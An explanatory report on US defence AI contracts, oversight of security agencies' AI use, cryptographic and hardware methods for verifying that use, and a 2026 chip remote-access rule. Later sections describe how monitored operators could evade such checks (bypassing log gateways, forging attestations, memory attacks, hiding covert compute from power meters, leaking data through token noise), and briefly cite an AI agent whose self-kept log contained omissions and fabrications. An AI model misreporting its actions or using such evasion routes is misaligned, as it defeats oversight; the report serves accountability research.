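Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle presumably measure how much computing the Department uses. Nvidia and Reflection are likely to see the least of the Department's use, since it can run its own copies of open models. TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia* notes that users can inspect and modify Nvidia's open Nemotron models. The Department could therefore remove the models' refusals. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that this openness improves security.

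### Objections and replies

In her letter of 6 July, Warren complained that the Department had told Congress nothing about the contracts except that they allowed lawful use on classified systems. She asked for the full text of all eight and asked whether the Department had offered any of the companies terms it had refused Anthropic.

The Department had reported that more than 1.3 million of its employees sent tens of millions of prompts and deployed hundreds of thousands of agents (AI programs that carry out tasks in several steps) in five months on GenAI.mil, its platform for unclassified work. If the number of prompts was 50 million, each person sent an average of about 38, or fewer than two a week. These figures do not cover classified use, and are hard to interpret even for unclassified use, since one official told Vincent in September that they could not build agents on GenAI.mil.

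Amodei called OpenAI's agreement "80% safety theater" in a leaked memo, though he was not a neutral judge. The 2025 contracts call for the developers to forecast the risks of their own products. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept that this is a conflict of interest and that the public needs independent assessments. The same objection applies to OpenAI's promise to verify compliance, because OpenAI would lose revenue if it reported a breach and ended the contract.

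The Department repeats what it told Anthropic, that the law already sets the limits. OpenAI says the Department told it that mass domestic surveillance is illegal and that the Department had no plans to conduct any. Michael defends using several suppliers by saying that relying on one company had left the military exposed if that company fell behind. Having several also makes it easier to replace one that objects to a use.

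More than 600 Google employees signed a letter to chief executive Sundar Pichai during the controversy over the company's contract. Google replied that it was proud to support national security as part of a "broad consortium" of companies, according to the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026).

OpenAI has since become more modest about its role. In July it published principles for national-security work, and *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) applies them to the Department's contract. OpenAI says in the principles that it is "not the right institution to oversee government use of AI" and that its visibility in highly sensitive settings "may appropriately be limited". The principles assign oversight to government officials, and add audit logs and misuse classifiers where the risk justifies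 them. They do not categorically rule out targeting, and OpenAI says that human judgment does not require a person to approve every action a system takes.

This is hard to reconcile with February's promise of independent verification. The principles cover many governments and police forces, so OpenAI may still be able to see more of the Pentagon's use than of theirs. But it has published no results from its checks on the Pentagon, such as how many requests the filters flagged or whether its staff ever raised a concern.

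OpenAI's models have spread to more of the Department. On 31 August, ChatGPT and Grok joined Gemini on GenAI.mil (Vincent, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, 2026). *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reports that ChatGPT's approval followed months of security testing. OpenAI says it supports legislation on the riskiest military uses of AI, including domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. In late November, *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) still raised the question of which uses OpenAI wanted Congress to write safeguards for.

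## What legislatures, inspectors and courts can see of security agencies' AI

OpenAI's principles of July 2026 leave oversight of government AI to public officials, and the Defense Department had taken much the same position when it rejected Anthropic's limits on Claude. There is a good case for this division. A supplier sees at most the text that an analyst sends to a model. An inspector with a security clearance can also read the file explaining why the analyst was interested in someone, and can question the analyst. Public overseers can also stop a programme, whereas a supplier that objects may simply lose the customer.

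Two former officials develop the argument in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, a pair of essays for the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank. Vinh Nguyen, who was the National Security Agency's first chief responsible AI officer, thinks Congress should set the limits on national-security AI rather than leave them to the executive alone. Michael Horowitz, who worked on new technology at the Pentagon, wants commanders to answer for how they use AI, but warns that this works only if the people enforcing the rules respect institutional checks and balances.

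Someone outside a security agency has to find out what it is doing. Whether they can depends on what officials are required to record and who may read those records.

### The framework of October 2024 and its repeal

On 24 October 2024 President Biden issued a national security memorandum on AI. The accompanying *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (White House, 2024) set rules for AI in *national security systems*. Federal law uses this term for systems that hold classified information or serve intelligence work, military command or weapons, including those that contractors run.

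The framework barred agencies from using AI to track people solely because they exercised constitutional rights such as free speech, or to infer someone's religion or politics from biometric data alone. It also required them to keep a human involved in actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. It required a risk assessment and testing for "high-impact" uses, such as identifying people in real time by their faces for military or police action, or labelling someone a suspected terrorist when this could affect their liberty or immigration status.

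Each year, every agency had to list its high-impact uses and describe each one's purpose, expected benefits and risks, and how it was managing those risks. The list went to the president's national security adviser, and the framework did not require agencies to send it to Congress or publish it. The public was to get a yearly count of *waivers* (permissions to skip one or more of the risk practices) and as much of the oversight officials' annual reports as secrecy allowed. Agency heads also had to publish any categories they added to the prohibited or high-impact uses.

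Even the national security adviser would have learned little about how much agencies used AI, because the list had one entry per use case and didn't require agencies to report volume. An agency could also have left out a tool for summarising intercepted messages if it judged the summaries were only one of several grounds for its decisions.

President Trump replaced Biden's memorandum on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinds it and "associated guidance". The new memorandum doesn't name the framework, but the framework existed to carry out Biden's memorandum, so it was very probably rescinded too.

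In a memorandum, Trump gave officials 90 days, until 3 September, to issue a new policy on AI in national security systems, with reporting requirements and a classified annex. The memorandum does not specify what agencies must report, who will read the reports or whether any of them will be public. It prohibits "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities" and makes commanders and agency heads responsible for compliance. Agencies may therefore still carry out any surveillance that is lawful and authorised by their superiors.

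In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), EPIC, a privacy group, accuses the administration of claiming to support civil liberties without acting on that claim. Horowitz sees "more continuity than change" in the policy. Both presidents placed responsibility with the chain of command, which supports his view. But Biden's framework specified what agencies had to record, while Trump left this to a later policy.

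Trump's memorandum requires agencies to use AI that is "controllable", which it defines to include the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes. This provision could help inspectors, because an agency that can monitor its system will probably have logs they can ask for.

### The public inventories

A 2020 order from Trump and the defence authorisation act for 2023 require civilian agencies to publish lists of their AI uses. The White House budget office's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) exempts the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. Other departments may leave out any AI that is part of a national security system.

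FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* counts about 3,600 uses on the resulting list, including pilots, planned projects and retired systems. NASA's total rose from 18 to 425, mainly because NASA began reporting research projects it had previously left out. The overall growth is therefore a poor measure of how much more the government is using AI.

In each entry, agencies must state the problem the AI is meant to solve, what it produces, when it started operating, the vendor and whether it involves personal information. For high-impact uses in operation, they must also report on testing, independent review, monitoring and whether people can appeal a decision. The form has no field for the number of users or requests, or for the amount of computing. Agencies also don't have to name the model inside a vendor's product, so one that uses Claude or GPT through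 Palantir can name only Palantir.

Agencies may also group common uses that are not high-impact, such as summarising long documents or writing code, instead of reporting each one separately. If freedom-of-information law allows them to keep an entry secret, they can remove it from the public list but must still submit it to OMB. They may not withhold an entry just to avoid embarrassment or hide a violation of the law.

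The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) publishes the most useful AI inventory for studying a security agency, because it includes Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) and the border police. FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* describes the January 2026 edition, which lists more than 200 uses of AI. Palantir appears for the first time, although people had long regarded the company as a DHS supplier. Palantir's ELITE tool uses generative AI to extract information from criminal records and warrants for deportation officers. DHS also lists Mobile Fortify, an app that compares faces and fingerprints with government records. Agents had used the app since May 2025, and the news site 404 Media reported on it before DHS listed it.

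The inventory can also become less informative over time. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* reports that DHS published a revised version in July, three months after the deadline for showing that its high-impact systems met the risk rules. The border police had reclassified an identity-checking app for travellers as not high-impact. They gave no reason and deleted the risk information they had published. DHS did explain its decision about a visa database, saying that officers used it only as an advanced search tool.

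Reviewers disagree about how well DHS complies. According to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026), the Government Accountability Office (GAO) found in February that the January edition contained the required information. In October, Levinson-Waldman and Stafford argued in *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* (2026) that DHS and ICE had not met even the Trump administration's minimal standards. GAO's review came before the July deletions, and an inventory can contain all the required information without being informative. GAO had earlier concluded that one of two cybersecurity tools in the DHS inventory was not AI.

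DHS has its own rules for the systems the public inventory leaves out. Its AI directive covers the department's intelligence units and national security systems, and prohibits improper large-scale surveillance. A revision that took effect in September 2026 lets the chief AI officer waive any requirement, including a prohibition. Biden's framework had allowed waivers only for risk practices. A critic quoted in FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* objects that these waivers need no independent review, have no expiry date and do not have to be reported to Congress. The chief AI officer must still document the reasons and stay within the law, according to MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits*. DHS's inspector general could therefore ask for the document, but would first need to know a waiver existed.

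### Inspectors, committees and the surveillance court

Several American bodies can obtain secret records that never appear in an inventory.

| Body | What it can obtain | Who reads the result | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors general | Records available to their agency; contractors' records by subpoena | Agency head and Congress | Unclassified reports |
| GAO | Agency records, with limits on intelligence activities | Congress | Unclassified reports |
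| Intelligence committees | Reports on all intelligence activities; other records by subpoena | Members and cleared staff | Some hearings and reports |
| Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court | Applications, procedures and reports of violations | Judges, the Justice Department and some committees | Redacted versions of important opinions |
| Defence committees | Reports required by the annual defence acts | Members and staff | Depends on classification |

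An *inspector general* is an official inside a department who audits it and reports to both its head and Congress. Biometric Update's *DHS's compliance with AI privacy, civil liberties requirements lacking, IG says* reports that an audit by the DHS inspector general found the department's governance of AI insufficient, which increased the risk to people's safety and rights. The audit is useful criticism of the department's procedures, but it doesn't show what any particular model did.

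Inspectors general also depend on the people they inspect. The defense secretary can stop an audit to protect national security, but Congress then receives a notice. In January 2025 Trump fired about 17 inspectors general, including the Defense Department's. A federal judge later ruled the firings illegal but did not reinstate the inspectors.

GAO works for Congress, so a president cannot stop its audits by dismissing an inspector. But GAO cannot sue for records of activities that the president has designated as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. It can therefore examine how ICE buys software much more easily than how the CIA uses a model.

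By law, intelligence agencies must keep the House and Senate intelligence committees "fully and currently informed". Members can ask about a particular programme and withhold its funds. But they struggle to know what to ask about, because a few dozen staff cover all the intelligence agencies and cannot discuss what they learn with most outside experts. The committees may become more demanding in January 2027, when Democrats take control of both chambers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that incoming committee chairs have promised investigations of surveillance and government technology.

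The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court reviews government surveillance in secret. Under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, it approves the general rules for collecting foreigners' messages from American companies and searching them, but it does not approve each target. In an opinion published in 2023, the court described more than 278,000 improper searches by the FBI. Justice Department lawyers could find such errors because the FBI kept a record of its searches.

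AI could make those records less complete. The law defines a *query* as the use of one or more terms to retrieve messages. The system logs a query when an analyst searches for a person's name, but if a model reads a whole collection and reports anyone who seems suspicious, the agency could argue that nobody used a search term. The court could reject that argument or write stricter rules, but only if someone told it how the model worked.

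Ordinary courts usually see even less, because people who suspect secret surveillance can rarely prove that it affected them. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to Section 702 for that reason. Anthropic could show that it was affected because the Defense Department had publicly banned its products.

Congress has also ordered some reports on AI through the annual defence acts. The act for 2024 requires the defence secretary to notify the defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive on autonomous weapons. That duty became important when Trump's June memorandum ordered an update of the directive. The act for 2025 requires regular reports, until the end of 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The act for 2026 created a Defense Department team to assess and oversee AI models. The reporting duties on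 weapons would not cover an intelligence unit that uses a model to read messages or draw up lists of suspects.

### National security exemptions in Europe

The European Union's AI Act is much stricter than American law for most users, but does not apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exemption depends on what the AI is used for, not the organisation using it, so it also covers a private contractor working for an intelligence service. EU treaties leave national security to the member states, which would probably have resisted a wider law.

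If an intelligence service passes an exempt system to the police for ordinary criminal investigations, the EU AI Act applies to that use. Police systems for tasks such as assessing evidence count as high-risk, and their users will have to register them once the high-risk rules take effect. The entries will go into a non-public section of an EU database, which only the European Commission and certain national authorities can read.

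The Council of Europe, a separate organisation of 46 countries, opened a convention on AI and human rights for signature in September 2024. It does not cover national defence. Governments also do not have to apply it to activities that protect national security, as long as those activities respect international law and democratic institutions.

European intelligence services must follow human-rights law despite the exemptions. In *Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights held that bulk interception requires safeguards at every stage, including independent supervision. In practice, national bodies carry out this supervision.

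### What Dutch and Canadian reviewers have found

The Dutch Review Committee on the Intelligence and Security Services (CTIVD) can log into the computer systems of the country's civilian and military intelligence services, so it does not have to wait for them to select documents.

In February 2022 the CTIVD reported on commercial tools that the two services used to search many public sources automatically. The tools could combine huge amounts of personal data, including leaked data, and so intrude far more deeply into people's lives than an officer looking up a single social media page. The services had relied on a general power to consult open sources, which was much better suited to simple lookups of that kind. The CTIVD concluded that the law did not provide adequate safeguards for automated searches with these tools. An annual inventory might have recorded the same software as "open-source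 research", which would not have shown how intrusive it was.

Canada's National Security and Intelligence Review Agency (NSIRA) has similarly broad access. It can demand any information that a federal department possesses or controls, except cabinet secrets. It reviews the intelligence services and other agencies that do security work, such as the border agency.

In one review, NSIRA examined how the border agency selects air passengers for closer checks before they land. A computer compares their travel data with "scenarios", combinations of indicators that officials associate with smuggling or terrorism. NSIRA found that the agency could not consistently show why its indicators pointed to a threat, which created a risk of discrimination. NSIRA had the right to see everything, but the agency's records were too imprecise to show that the agency had always used the data for permitted purposes.

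This problem could be worse with a language model. A reviewer can at least read a scenario, because it is a written rule, but an analyst may ask a model to find "anything unusual" and get a different answer the next day. A reviewer would need the prompt, the data, the answer and the exact version of the model to understand what happened.

Neither body's findings are automatically binding, and ministers generally decide whether to follow the recommendations. However, a temporary Dutch law of 2024 gave the CTIVD power to stop some operations against foreign hackers. Both bodies publish reports with the secret parts removed, so outsiders can learn about a weakness in a system without learning whom it affected.

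### When a contractor holds the logs

Inspectors may still be able to get an agency's records when it uses a contractor's software. In the example of the intelligence analyst at the start, Palantir's application runs on the agency's own network and stores the log there, so an inspector general can demand the log like any other agency record. Palantir might have to explain how to read the log, but it could not withhold it on the grounds that it owns the software.

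Access is less certain if the contractor runs the service on its own machines. American inspectors general can subpoena companies, but a subpoena may take time and cannot recover a log the company has already deleted. NSIRA has a right to information that a department controls, so its access to records on a supplier's server may depend on the contract. Access is much simpler if the contract gives the security agency ownership of all logs.

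Contracts of the kind the Defense Department signed with AI developers in 2025 also have their own audit rules. When such a contract covers a prototype, federal law generally requires a clause that lets GAO examine the companies' records if payments exceed $5 million, though the Department can waive the clause in some cases. GAO can examine only records that relate to the contract, and it cannot get prompts from a developer that never received them.

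The Department has made stronger demands of companies that supply AI coding services. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that, since September 2026, approved services have had to let designated authorities audit and monitor their use. Development teams must also record which models and versions they used. These rules apply only to writing software, but similar records of the models used in intelligence analysis could help an inspector.

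A Canadian case shows why a supplier's records of use can be valuable. Clearview AI sells a service that searches billions of online photographs for a matching face. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police, the national police force, at first wrongly denied using it. In June 2021 Canada's privacy commissioner reported that the force could not satisfactorily account for the vast majority of its searches. The commissioner knew the number of searches from Clearview's records.

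If only the agency holds the log, an inspector has to trust that nobody there has edited it, unless the software makes edits detectable. But sending a copy to the supplier would expose secret work to a private company, which is what a classified network is meant to prevent.

A voluntary accord signed at the White House on 29 September 2026 did not address this problem. President Trump and six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, agreed to internal controls, a board committee and an external auditor for each company, the Associated Press reported. The reported terms place no duties on the agencies that buy AI. An auditor could check whether OpenAI's filters work as the company claims if the government gave it access to the classified network. An auditor at Anthropic would find no record of what officials had asked Claude on such a network.

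## Technical records that could prove use without revealing content

Researchers in cryptography and computer security are looking for ways to make an agency's own logs trustworthy without sending anyone a copy. They want outsiders to be able to confirm that an agency followed a rule, such as using only a tested version of a model, without reading any of its requests.

Most of this research is about treaties in which rival states would limit their AI development. The *prover* runs the computers, and the *verifier* wants evidence of what the computers did. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), describes six ways to check compliance with such a treaty. Three are technical: security features in the chips, taps on the cables between them, and sensors such as power meters. The others are whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and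 spying. Baker and colleagues think that the methods that rely on people need little preparation, but that operators could probably evade the technical ones until much more research has been done.

The paper deals with projects that use thousands of chips for months. A security agency can summarise intercepted messages with far fewer chips, but the techniques could also work on a small scale. The agency would be the prover, and the verifier could be an inspector general, a court or the model's developer.

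### Logs that show deletions

A *cryptographic hash* is a short code that a program calculates from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, changing one letter gives a completely different hash, and nobody can reconstruct the file from it. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling what AI agents may do, uses hashes to link the entries in a log:

1. The software numbers each new entry and records what happened, with a hash of any confidential content.
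2. It calculates a hash of this entry and the previous entry's hash together, and stores the result.
3. A checker later recalculates all the hashes from the beginning and reports the first that doesn't match.

If someone alters entry 5,000, its hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 5,001. The agency can still destroy the confidential text when its retention period ends, because the chain depends only on the text's hash. An inspector could then confirm that an analyst sent a request at 10:14 without being able to read it. (An outsider could guess a very short request by hashing likely wordings, so the software should add a random number to each one.)

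The technique is much older than today's AI models. *NovaFabric* (2026) traces it to Haber and Stornetta, who linked hashes to prove when documents existed. Schneier and Kelsey later adapted the idea to protect logs on computers that an attacker might take over. Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites, now uses a related method across the internet.

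A hash chain does not stop an administrator who controls the whole log from altering it undetected. As *BioFirewall* (2026) explains, the administrator can cut off the latest entries, which leaves a shorter but valid chain, or rewrite the log from any point and recalculate the hashes. Someone else therefore has to hold a copy of the latest hash. An inspector general who received it every evening could detect any later change to that day's entries.

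The chain also can't reveal a request that the software never logged. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) cites an experiment with 28 omissions and fabrications in the log that an AI agent's software kept about itself. The hash chain exposed none of them, while a log kept outside that software exposed all 28. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a working recorder for AI agents, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals. An agency's log would therefore be more reliable if every request had to pass through a separate gateway that wrote the log.

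### Remote attestation and confidential computing

In *remote attestation*, a chip signs a statement identifying the software its machine is running. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) describes how this works on current processors. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, which uses them to derive a private signing key. The manufacturer also publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip.

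1. As the machine starts, it hashes each layer of software that it loads.
2. The verifier sends a random number, so that the prover can't reuse an old statement.
3. The chip signs a statement containing the hashes and the random number.
4. The verifier checks the signature and the number, and compares the hashes with those of the approved software.

If the machine also hashes the model weights and the developer's filters, the statement can show that an agency has loaded the approved model with those filters, without revealing what anyone has asked the model.

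*Confidential computing* makes such statements possible by providing a protected area of the machine, where memory is encrypted with keys that the cloud company's software never holds. The company can see that a machine is busy but can't read the requests or answers. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how Nvidia extends the protection to groups of AI chips by encrypting the links between them. Four months earlier, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) had described the technology as better suited to checks on single chips. It also said that attesting AI work to a regulator still "requires R&D", and encrypting the links doesn't by itself remove that need.

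The slowdown is small. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) puts it at less than 7% for a model with 8 billion parameters and almost nothing for one with 70 billion. But the designers mainly had software attacks in mind. *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes two attacks disclosed in 2025, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, in which someone fits a device between a computer's memory modules and their slots and uses it to extract secrets. This is difficult in a cloud company's guarded data centre, but an agency with its own servers could take as long as it liked.

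### Sending the supplier an alert without the text

In August 2026 OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, a commercial system that limits what the company learns about a customer's requests. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes how the system automatically reviews related requests together and keeps the text in encrypted storage that the customer controls. The customer receives any alert in full, while OpenAI sees only its category and severity unless the customer shares more. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that OpenAI was testing the system with early customers.

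A similar system could give Anthropic a summary of the risk scores that Claude Gov records and Anthropic can't read. An agency would want proof that Anthropic received the summary and nothing else. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built for this, called CORDE. Before the software sends any data out of the protected area, it must record their exact contents, the recipient and the reason in a log that the customer can inspect, and wait for the log to confirm the entry. In a test with an Nvidia H100 on Microsoft's cloud, this added 0.44% to the time an AI agent took to complete its tasks.

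A dishonest provider could still record its disclosures in one log and show the customer another, and both logs would pass every check. CORDE prevents this by giving each log its own key and tying the AI service to a single log. Shiina and colleagues assume that the hardware is secure, that the customer or a trusted auditor has reviewed the code, and that the provider won't cheat in ways customers could detect. They don't try to stop leaks through the timing of messages, which an intelligence agency would probably worry about.

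*Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk by OpenAI engineer Tetali, lists software updates among the practical challenges for such systems, along with appeals and incidents. Each update changes the hashes in the chip's statement, so someone has to approve the new version before the checks will pass again.

### Re-running a random sample

Attestation requires the verifier to trust the chip's manufacturer. A verifier who would rather not rely on the manufacturer can rerun some of the logged work and check whether it produces the same answers. Suppose an analyst asks for a list of protest organisers, and someone replaces the request in the log with one for a weather summary. When the verifier runs the weather request, the output will not match the recorded list of names.

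Reproducing an answer exactly is difficult. A model uses random numbers to choose each token, so the log has to include the seed, which is the number the software used to generate them. Different chips also round numbers slightly differently, which occasionally changes a token. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) presents a test that tolerates these differences. The verifier feeds the request and the recorded answer through a trusted copy of the model and measures how far each recorded token is from the one the copy would have chosen. This is quicker than generating the answer again, because the model can process the whole text at once.

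In experiments on three open models, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. With 300 tokens, the test could detect almost perfectly whether a provider had secretly used a compressed version of the model, at a false-alarm rate of up to 1%. The test created no extra work for the provider, but its simplest version missed some smaller changes to the largest model when the provider and verifier used different chips.

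An earlier method, *TOPLOC* (2025), compares fingerprints of the model's internal calculations. In its own tests, it detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision. But Karvonen and colleagues point out that a dishonest provider could write any answer it liked and calculate matching fingerprints afterwards.

The verifier doesn't have to re-run everything. If a share *p* of the entries is false and the verifier checks *k* entries at random, then:

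chance of finding at least one false entry = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If 1% of entries are false and the verifier checks 300 at random, the chance of finding at least one false entry is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. This assumes that checking a false entry always reveals it. Checking 300 entries works about as well for a log of ten million as for one of a hundred thousand. The verifier must choose the entries after receiving the latest hash, since otherwise the agency could correct them first.

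Rare abuse is much harder to find. If ten entries in ten million are false, 300 checks have a 0.03% chance of finding one, and the verifier would need about three million checks to reach 95%. Sampling is therefore better at exposing a large programme that falsifies its records than at exposing an officer who hides a few searches for a former partner.

False alarms add up in the same way. If the test wrongly rejects 1% of honest entries, 300 checks of an entirely honest log have a 95% chance of raising at least one. The verifier can retest a suspicious entry with stricter settings. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya's working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, recommends that both sides agree beforehand on how to investigate a mismatch, so that a cheat can't dismiss it as a malfunction and the verifier doesn't treat every software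 bug as cheating.

*Zero-knowledge proofs*, which show mathematically that a calculation is correct without revealing its inputs, could make re-running it unnecessary. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) favours them because the verifier needn't trust any hardware, but identifies the computation they require as the main problem. Jois, Kayman and Ozdemir (2026) put the time at hundreds of seconds per query for models with billions of parameters, and propose a lighter method based on sampling.

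### Finding work that nobody logged

An agency could keep an accurate log of harmless work while running a forbidden programme on the same machines. Re-running the logged work would not reveal the programme, so some researchers want to account for everything the chips do.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a device that hashes all traffic entering and leaving a data centre. The verifier receives only the hashes, but can later select some and require the operator to produce the matching data for checking in a secure facility. A simple glass splitter gives the operator a copy of everything sent to the verifier, so the operator can confirm that it contains only hashes. The device is still a design, and nobody has tested it in full.

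It would also leave a way to smuggle out results. Because re-running has to tolerate small differences, an operator could hide about 0.1 bits of information in each token of an answer. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 200,000 chips working at full capacity could leak 40 megabits a second this way, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. A list of 10,000 names of 20 characters each would fit in about 16 million tokens of ordinary-looking answers.

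A power meter is simpler, but its readings are ambiguous because some calculations use much more energy than others. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) measured Nvidia A100 chips to find out how much work an operator could hide from a meter. In the worst case, the readings were consistent with hidden work equal to 116% of the machine's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work may use a faster number format. A schedule they designed to evade the meter hid at least 41%.

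The limit fell to 5.9% when the verifier could re-run the declared work and impose the tightest restrictions considered. On a cluster of 10,000 chips, that is still the full capacity of 590 chips. By the earlier rule of thumb for rented computing, an agency could use that capacity to process billions of short messages a month.

### On an air-gapped network

An intelligence agency could combine several of these methods. A gateway on its classified network would log every request and add it to the hash chain. Each evening an officer would take the latest hash to the inspector general, on paper if necessary, since a common type of hash is only 64 characters long. The daily hash is the same length however many requests the agency sent, so it wouldn't reveal the volume of work.

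Later, a cleared inspector would enter the network, choose 300 entries and re-run them on a computer that the agency doesn't control. The computer would need a copy of the weights whose hash the developer had confirmed. The inspector would leave with a "pass" or "fail", which the agency could clear for release more easily than a report on the requests. The developer could then learn whether its model was running unaltered, without needing access to the network.

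| Method | Who holds the keys or reference copy | What leaves the network | How an agency that controls the hardware could cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash-chained log | The inspector holds the latest hash | One hash a day | Bypass the gateway so that nothing is logged |
| Remote attestation | The chip holds the signing key, and its maker certifies it | A signed statement, or the inspector's result | Extract the key and forge statements |
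| Confidential computing | The chip holds the memory keys | Only the alerts agreed in advance | Attack the memory directly |
| Re-running a sample | The inspector holds a trusted copy of the model | A pass or fail | Do forbidden work on other machines |

The seriousness of the problems in the last column depends on the customer. A domestic agency and its inspector work for the same government and may both trust an American chip maker. Forging attestations would also require technical staff willing to deceive the inspector and keep quiet about it. A rival state's agency is a much harder case. Cankaya assumes that neither side can trust the other's chips, and notes that nuclear arms-control researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, succeeding only with extremely simple devices.

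All these methods also need the agency's cooperation. They could help an allied ministry show that it is complying with the terms of a sale, but a foreign service that rents chips through a front company would not agree to install the gateway.

### The risk of creating a new target

A security agency could object that the monitoring system would itself be worth attacking, because a complete log of the agency's requests would show a spy whom the agency was watching and what it didn't yet know. Equipment from a supplier or inspector might also contain a hidden way to send secrets out. Baker and colleagues accept that verification can expose sensitive information and concentrate power, and they recommend strictly limiting its scope and carefully vetting the devices.

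In reply, Cankaya proposes keeping confidential data inside the monitored building, even during re-runs. Only hashes and short results would leave, through equipment that lets the prover check every message. Computers belonging to each side would have to agree on a result before anyone outside received it. A malicious device could still leak one bit of information by deliberately causing an error, so the two sides would also limit how many errors they tolerate.

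This addresses concerns about hidden transmitters better than those about the log. Agencies already keep records of requests in software such as Palantir's, so the log may not be an entirely new target. But sampling works only if the agency keeps the text long enough for someone to check it, and the longer it keeps the text, the more a thief could steal.

### Proving which model ran, and why

Together, attestation and re-running could provide good evidence that a particular model produced a particular answer to a particular request, but neither can show why the analyst sent the request.

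An agency could require analysts to enter a warrant number with each request, and the gateway could check the number against a list from the court. This would stop requests with no warrant number, but it would not show that the warrant covered the people in the messages. An analyst could also enter a valid number from another case.

An AI model could also read the sampled requests inside the secure facility and report only suspected violations. Cankaya includes such "inspector agents" and considers forbidden use of an approved model the hardest violation to detect. The working paper acknowledges that a request's intended purpose can be hard to define in a program. The inspecting model would also lack the warrant and the rest of the case file unless someone supplied them.

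Rules that do not depend on purpose are much easier to check. A contract could require the agency to use a certain version of the model, keep the filters on, limit accounts to certain units, or stay under a monthly request limit. OpenAI's limit on use by the NSA is a rule of this kind, but its ban on "deliberate" surveillance of Americans depends on intent. Evidence of intent is more likely to come from people and documents. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) includes whistleblowers and search warrants among 28 possible ways to verify limits on AI research.

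## The US rule on remote access to chips, November 2026

On 19 November 2026 the US government published a rule that requires companies that sell or rent out chips to find out much more about who uses them. A government that wants to stop a foreign agency from renting chips through a front company has to work through these companies, because the agency will not let an inspector sample its logs.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) as an *interim final rule*, so it took effect on publication although the public can still comment. The rule closes much of the gap that let Chinese companies rent chips abroad that they could not buy, and formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's summary, *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), BIS is concerned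 that foreign actors could use advanced computing to develop weapons of mass destruction faster, attack critical infrastructure and upset the military balance.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the rule, but says in its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it and directed its release. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI.) The law firm WilmerHale, in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), takes this as a sign that departments disagreed about whether to issue the rule.

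### When a supplier needs a licence

The rule adds § 744.24 to the EAR. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced AI chips, or servers containing them, to a foreign data centre if it knows that the data centre gives or will give certain companies access to more than 12,000,000 "aggregate TPP". Total processing performance (TPP) is BIS's measure of a chip's computing power, and aggregate TPP is the sum for a group of chips.

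These companies are headquartered, or have an ultimate parent headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) counts 22 countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. A Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing company therefore counts as Chinese. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that China includes Hong Kong for export-control purposes.

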